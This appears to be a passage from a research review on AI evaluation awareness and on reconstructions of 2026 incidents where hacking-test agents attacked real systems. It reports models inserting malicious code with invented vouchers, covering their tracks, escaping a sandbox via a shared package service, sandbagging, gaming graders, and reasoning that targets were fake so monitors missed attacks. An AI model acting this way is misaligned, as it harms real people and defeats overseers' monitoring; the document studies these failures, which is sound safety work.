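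| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The model recognised coding and mathematics benchmarks as easily as alignment tests. In SWE-Bench an agent works on real software, so running real code is not enough to keep a model from recognising a test. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. These features are part of the task, so a more realistic operating system would not remove them.

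Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. Even the 26.8% for tests of scheming comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the figure was 43.7%. In 13 of the other 14 tests it was 4% or less. An average across tests can therefore be a poor guide to how much awareness affects any one test.

The detector also mistook some real conversations for tests, often when people were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were tests, it would flag nearly all 100 and about 530 of the 9,900 real ones, so most of the flagged conversations would be real. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would therefore still behave well with some real users, while one that became careless when it suspected a simulation could harm those users.

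The close match between real and replayed conversations is good evidence for using recordings, but it comes from an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own chats. A new model would have to continue from another model's replies, which might look unfamiliar to it.

Replays with simulated tools were easier to recognise. On its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of replays and in GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models had produced those conversations, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. On tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks, so awareness that the models put into words does not explain Astra's better result.

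### Awareness that the model does not mention

Monitors can count recognition only when a model writes it in its reasoning. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, suggested that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 2% of the simulated hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, but there could also be many runs outside the 2% in which the model would have recognised the test if it had considered the matter.

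The mixture formula shows how much this could matter. The rate among aware runs cannot be below zero, so the rate when unaware cannot exceed

observed rate / (1 − a).

The safety lab Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs (0.17%). Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. If Astra recognised the test in half of the labelling runs, it falsified labels in at most 0.34% of the rest, which is still low. But if it also recognised the test in most of the others without showing it in its reasoning, bringing the total to 99%, the rate in the remaining runs could be as high as 17%. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

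Some researchers discard every run with visible signs of awareness. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) does this after inspecting each agent's private notes, but acknowledges that the remaining agents may be aware without saying so. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) saw substantial reasoning about the test environment from GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

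The same problem affects comparisons between model generations. The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 made fewer unsanctioned attacks in the hacking exercises, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model can try to satisfy a grader without deciding whether it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. In one example, a model is told not to use code to calculate. It considers using code anyway, reasons that someone inspecting the conversation would see it, and decides to obey. That reasoning would be worrying in real use too, because the model might disobey when it thought nobody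 could check.

Metagaming increased while OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment environments. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming still rose. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

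Thinking about a grader doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, since it may guess wrongly what the grader will reward. In several of OpenAI's alignment tests, misbehaviour stayed common or increased as metagaming rose. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, describes a model that noted that the correct answer in an evaluation might be to refuse to pour a liquid, but poured it after guessing that the evaluation probably required it. On average, though, models in that benchmark behaved more safely when they showed awareness of being evaluated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it showed awareness and 39% of the others.

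Later training of o3 changed the two things together in some tests but not in others:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misbehaviour before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row meant that the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about the grader. OpenAI now calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on reasoning about the grader in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. Its monitor has to infer this from the model's written reasoning, so the label does not establish what caused the action.

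### Real and imagined errors in tool results

AISI's hacking exercises provide the clearest measurements of simulation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 scenarios in which a language model wrote every tool result, and they could read the models' full reasoning. They distinguished between a model thinking that a service such as GitHub was a copy and thinking that its tool results were fabricated. Suspecting a copy is reasonable even in a genuine hacking exercise, which may well include a copy of GitHub on working computers. Fabricated results, where no command has run, occur only with a tool simulator.

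In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in less than 10%. Most of the models, in a majority of their runs, at least considered whether internet services were simulated. All except Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many made both statements in the same run. AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of a real incident because it considered the model's awareness too high.

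These rates also depend on how researchers look for the statements. Souly and colleagues found that their monitors sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation when reading a whole transcript at once, because Astra's reasoning was written so differently from that of earlier models. The researchers therefore also checked each message and block of reasoning separately.

Astra was right about some errors. The faulty CAPTCHA, for instance, compared a true-or-false value with a piece of text, so the comparison could never succeed. But Astra also claimed that a file's hash was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. In one exercise, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. It examined a security certificate that the simulator had generated, reasoned that no simulation could have a genuine one, and concluded that it had reached the real GitHub.

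A count of such statements therefore measures how suspicious a model is, and only indirectly how realistic the simulation is. If the count rises with a new model, developers should check a sample of the alleged errors by hand before blaming the simulator.

### A cause or an excuse

A model that calls its target fake and then attacks it may not be attacking because of that belief. It may already favour the attack and produce the belief to justify it. The distinction changes the forecast, as 100 invented runs show:

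| | Said the target was fake | Did not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Behaved | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the earlier example of simulation awareness, the model misbehaved in 30% of the runs in which it called the target fake and 10% of the others. If the belief caused the difference, a perfectly convincing environment would lower the overall rate from 20% to 10%. If the belief was only an excuse, the rate would stay at 20%, and the model would give another justification or none. Discarding the 50 runs in which the model called the target fake would give 10% in both cases, which would be half the true rate if the belief was an excuse.

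The evidence that a model used simulation as an excuse is strongest for Mythos 5. In July 2026 it attacked a software project maintained by a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues later asked several models whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, though many human developers have such files. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

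Random errors would have pointed both ways. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Most of this evidence comes from the model's answers to a direct question rather than from what it wrote before acting, although a preliminary look at its reasoning found similar patterns. In other runs, Mythos 5 continued the attack in circumstances where it said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person.

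Astra is a harder case because language models had invented its tool results. Even so, it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may have contributed to its attacks but could not determine how much.

An experiment with o3 suggests that how much a model talks about being evaluated can depend on its incentives as well as on the test's realism. In both versions of a question-answering test, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version a high score would prevent its deployment, and in the other a low score would. As training progressed, the model talked more about the evaluation only in the version that gave it a reason to score badly, so it may have been using the evaluation as an excuse. In alignment tests, however, OpenAI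 reports that o3's recognition of the test did have a causal effect on how often it misbehaved.

A developer could test whether a model misbehaves because it believes it is in a simulation by planting a visible flaw, such as an impossible file hash, in a random half of otherwise identical runs. If the flaw made the model call the environment fake more often but left its rate of misbehaviour unchanged, the stated belief would probably be an excuse. Comparing runs in which the model did and did not mention a simulation cannot settle the question, because the model's plans may affect what it mentions.

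Misbehaviour in a test still matters when the model sincerely believes it is in a simulation, because models can hold the same belief in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a simulation awareness rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI's report on Astra gives the same percentage for internal coding conversations but calls it evaluation awareness, so the figure may include both kinds. With the rates of 10% and 30% used above, awareness in 0.76% of runs would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.15 percentage points. But in a set of 54,218 real tasks, the model would doubt that the work was real in about 410. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. That seems right for establishing that a failure can happen, though how often it happens remains uncertain.

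### The cues that each design gives away

The cues differ between the parts of an environment:

| Part | Cues it can give away | What the model may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Task written for a test | Exam-style wording, a standard file name, a goal nobody could reach honestly | Someone is evaluating it |
| Recorded conversation | Few in ordinary chat, possibly another model's style in earlier replies | Usually nothing |
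| Simulated user | Unusual politeness, every detail in one message | The person is not real |
| Tool simulator | Contradictions, wrong hashes, faulty web pages | No command has run |
| Running software | Clocks that start at zero, no history, missing or broken services | It is in a sandbox |

The entry for simulated users is inferred from how they write, because the studies of simulated customers measured whether judges could spot them, not whether the tested agents did.

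Models recognise simulations built from running software mainly by their starting state. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that look after a simulated crew and its life-support equipment. At first every reading was zero because the equipment had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked." The sensors' timestamps also counted up from zero, and crew members sometimes vanished briefly from their compartments. The researchers ran the equipment for 24 simulated hours before each test and corrected the other faults. After that, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three reports from 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of them. The agents may still have suspected it without reporting it.

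In one of those three reports, an agent cited the equipment's physical consistency as a reason to disbelieve an attacker's instructions. Computed behaviour has an advantage in consistency because a designer has to fix a simulated clock or airflow only once for it to be right in every run, while a tool simulator can produce a new contradiction at any call.

Interacting with a running environment may also distract models from the possibility that they are being tested. In *SayDo*, models suspected an evaluation in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single exchange, but in 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely mentioned that the surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images did not look like photographs. However, most of the suspicions came from one model, so the difference may not hold for others.

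A model can recognise a simulation from an unconvincing task, even if the environment is convincing. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reconstructs a real security incident, and its agents most often guessed that someone was testing whether they would make up data when a task was impossible. One model, GLM 5.2, noticed that a proxy, the program it was supposed to use to fetch a file, was broken. It concluded that the task was an artificial test of ability, which encouraged it to try hacks outside its assignment. But OpenAI's own agents had recognised a well-known public benchmark during the real incident, so removing every sign of a test would have made the reconstruction less accurate. To predict failures, an environment needs to produce about as much awareness of being tested as the model will have in real use, which may be a lot for an agent that works on benchmarks.

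## The 2026 security incidents and their reconstruction in simulation

In 2026, AI agents at three organisations attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Researchers later rebuilt parts of these events, mostly with simulated tools, to learn which models would do the same. This is the closest thing to a test of both behavioural emulation and mechanistic modelling on the same failure, though nobody planned it as a comparison.

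### The July incident at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Agents had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

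Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise and invented people to vouch for the change. A human maintainer rejected the change. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

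GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run. According to OpenAI, one of them used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Another agent had posted messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI had set up the runs separately and had not planned to test cooperation between them. Because of this contact between agents, the 10 runs were not independent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

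AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated network, but it had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. It had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt cannot be the full explanation, because agents also exceeded their authorisation in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

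The blogger Willison (2026) calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising", since the agents had open internet access and no filters. OpenAI had announced a similar incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's began, which lends his view some support. However, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment, which AISI's agents did not need to do.

### Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs that could have had internet access. According to the prompts, there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

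In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious.

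OpenAI's agents had to escape the test environment before they could do any harm. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test computers could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was meant to reduce their contact with the outside world. Agents used the service as a message board and exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them solve their test problems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

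| Organisation | Intended internet access | When the attacks took place | When staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open | 25–28 July | 28 July |
| Anthropic | None | January (Opus 4.6), from April (the others) | August (Opus 4.6), late July (the others) |
| OpenAI | None, or limited and controlled | 8–13 July | 19–20 July |

### What earlier tests had shown

Anthropic audits its models before release with an internal tool similar to Petri. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, concludes that these audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The audits had shown milder forms. Claude Fable 5, for example, had fixed prices in a business simulation, rationalising the practice after describing it as unethical. But no audit had combined a hacking task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was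 real or simulated.

The audits also missed a difference between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had trained on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because its employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. On a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a larger set of such exercises averaged about 2.8.

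OpenAI had much clearer warnings from software in operation. In May, agents in training that could not reach the files they needed began leaving notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen signs of both behaviours. On 26 June agents took administrator-level control of the service. A security alert the next day led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents kept using their control of the service until their heavy activity crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents began getting out again the next day.

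The environment had therefore produced this failure repeatedly, in forms nobody had written a test for, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response. An independent analysis by METR and the research group Redwood Research doesn't cover those signs. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

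Language-model monitors can also miss such failures. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Resuming the recorded attack

Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point in AISI's incident where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced wording in the model's summary of its work that described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Ten models each continued from there 225 times with simulated tools, and the amount of added information varied.

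Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. With about four additions, it usually said, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Across the ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack, though Opus 5.5 never did.

Anthropic used similar replays to find out what its models had been responding to. Before any changes to the scenario, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. Opus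 4.7's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the company was real. A record of the original run could not have established this, because it covers only one set of conditions.

In July, Anthropic pointed out that its newest model was the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, that model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

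When a replay tests a different model from the one recorded, that model has to continue an attack it might never have started. Anthropic therefore considers its replays with newer models an unreliable guide to what those models would do from the start.

### Rates in new simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues measured how widespread the behaviour was using the same 100 simulated scenarios they used for their figures on awareness. In each, an agent took over a difficult hacking exercise after many failed attempts, and the internet appeared to be reachable. The most severe action was an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

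| Model | Runs | Attempted the most severe action | Main reason given for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
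| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected an attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same attitude might attack. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for not attacking, though it was also more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the transcript length limit before the exercise ended.

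AISI's original runs allow a rough check on these rates. At least one unsanctioned action occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The simulation ranked the two models in the same order, with a gap about as wide, but its rates for the most severe action alone were more than double the real rates for any unsanctioned action. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out, while in some of the real runs the task was solvable as intended. Since only one Sol run included an unsanctioned action, the similarity in the gap could be due to chance.

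Anthropic's own simulated version produced very different numbers for some of the same models. Its auditor ran a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and the grader counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity:

| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: delivering malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
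| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |

The broader definition explains part of the difference. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, much closer to Anthropic's 39%. Anthropic also warns that its auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. Mythos 5 was the worst of these models by a wide margin in both simulations. But a developer deciding whether to release Opus 5 would have reason to decide differently at 1% than at 31%.

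### Finding the failure and measuring it

Environments with running software and a live connection exposed these failures by accident. Once researchers knew what to look for, they used simulations to measure how common the failures were. The two designs therefore seem to have clearly separate uses, and this agrees with the theory that interacting components can produce failures nobody listed.

The failure was not hard to produce in simulation. If Mythos 5 attempts the most severe action in 60% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in three runs with independently chosen scenarios is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Anthropic could probably have found the failure before release, using tools it already had, if someone had thought of the situation. The audits lacked the right scenario, and more realistic tool results would not have supplied it.

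That scenario arose in the connected environments largely through mistakes. AISI's prompt was faulty in some runs, and Anthropic's partner had left a connection open. In the fourth Anthropic incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. Running software can go wrong in ways its operators don't know about, whereas someone writing a simulated scenario has to think of a mistake before including it. This is an advantage for finding unanticipated failures, but it comes more from the messiness of a working system than from the accuracy of any component.

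AISI's incident is weak evidence for component-built environments as a method. AISI's test range did not contain the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, so if the range had been sealed, the agent would have found nobody to contact. Access to the real internet and real people exposed the failure, and no responsible tester would repeat that on purpose. A safe version would need substitutes for the people, probably played by language models, which would make it a hybrid.

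The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence. The message board grew out of a package service, shared credentials and many agents with blocked tasks, all inside OpenAI's own systems. It could have appeared in a well-sealed environment and done no harm. An emulated package service would probably have returned a plausible result to each agent separately, so a note left by one agent would never have reached another. Anthropic's simulation of the attack replaced the other agents with notes written in advance. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but an Opus 4.8 variant trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The experiment gives some evidence about an individual agent's willingness to attack, but it cannot show whether a group of agents would invent the message board.

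Nobody has counted how many component-built tests found nothing, or how many simulated audits revealed something unexpected. The six runs in Anthropic's first review are about 4 per 100,000 of the 141,006 that could have had internet access, but nobody has reported how many did have it or how many agents had any reason to use it. AISI had allowed internet access in earlier cyber tests, apparently without noticing a comparable incident, and was still auditing those tests when it published its report. The incidents show that component-built environments can expose unanticipated failures, but not that they do so more often per test, or per pound spent, than simulated ones.

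In simulation, Souly and colleagues also saw a broader range of behaviour from GPT-6 Astra than in the original incident, including harmless contributions made to win a maintainer's trust before a malicious one. In scenarios without a summary of earlier work, the model also set up fake accounts to obtain free computing power. Anthropic found that models tried to get past the limits of a simulated sandbox during ordinary programming and data work, without being asked to hack anything. Mythos 5 did so in 59% of those runs. Anthropic describes it as the worst model on this test, but the company's published chart shows 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

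These discoveries are all similar to a failure that researchers already knew about. Simulated scenarios seem to be most productive for finding failures of this kind. A tester can vary one known incident in hundreds of ways in a few days, and some of the variations will produce behaviour that was not in the original. Testers still need a first example to vary, and in 2026 it came from working systems.

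### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

After its incident, OpenAI built a test based on the same kind of hacking problem. It chose the hardest problems from a public benchmark and hid a second copy of the answer in a supporting service that the model was not authorized to attack. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on such a service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cites this as part of its evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

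AISI's scenarios rank the two models the other way round:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Souly and colleagues: attempted to deliver malicious code | 6% | 29% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues: the same action in a later set of runs | 7% | 32% |

The system card includes an early version of AISI's results, in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, argues that OpenAI does not justify several of its claims about alignment, including the claim that some of Astra's better behaviour is good news and not a warning sign.

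Safeguards cannot explain the reversal, because both organisations ran the models without the filters that block hacking. The released product has those filters, so neither test estimates how often it would cause such harm. Astra's zero is also unlikely to reflect a lack of ability, because the planted service was about as hard to attack as the benchmark's easier problems, and Sol, a weaker model, mounted serious attacks on it.

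Astra may have learned to avoid this particular kind of failure. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the test or reproduce the incident, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Two further tests, which OpenAI built after Astra's training had ended, suggest that the improvement was not confined to one scenario. Sol tried to get round an automatic safety reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When an access error or other warning blocked them, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

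All three of OpenAI's tests concern a barrier or service close to the agent's own task. AISI's scenarios offered a target far outside the task and a list of permitted networks that did not mention the internet. The improvement may have carried over to situations like those in OpenAI's tests but not to those in AISI's scenarios. That would be a form of overfitting even if Astra had never seen the test, because OpenAI used the same incident to decide both what to fix and what to test. Anthropic's reconstructions face the same risk now that they are a standard part of its pre-release testing.

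Stating the limits of the task explicitly made the most severe action much less common. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led to severe actions by Astra and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe action fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a larger change in rate than the gap between Astra and Sol in AISI's main results. A company that always states the limits of a task clearly should expect a much lower rate than 29%, though not zero.

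A scripted user may also have contributed. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Each time it received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sol never asked. A real operator who read the question might have refused, which would have made Astra the safer model in those runs. The automatic reply is realistic for an agent working unattended, since it is the default in a widely used testing framework, but the measured rate applies only to unattended work.

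Awareness of being tested could have affected both tests, in opposite directions. Astra usually stated that AISI's tool results were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to attack. In OpenAI's test, it often reasoned about how it would be graded, mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, and this suspicion may have led it to decide that the examiner wanted it to stop. Sol also discussed the possibility that the service was a trap, but it attacked the service more than half the time, which is a reason for caution about that explanation.

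AISI's successive versions of the environment offer a little evidence about simulation awareness. After the early results, the researchers made the environment more convincing, and Astra's rate rose from 12% to 29%. If the attacks had happened mainly because the model didn't believe the environment was real, this change should have reduced them. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also allowed longer runs, which gave the model more time to reach the final stage, and they may have counted the behaviour differently.

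Researchers could separate these explanations by running Sol and Astra on both kinds of target, first with working software, which OpenAI's test appears to use, and then with language models simulating every tool, as in AISI's test. The instructions and the operator's replies would stay the same. If Astra still attacked outside projects but left the planted service alone with both kinds of tools, the type of target would explain the reversal. If its attacks disappeared with working software in an isolated copy of the internet, AISI's simulator would be the more likely cause.
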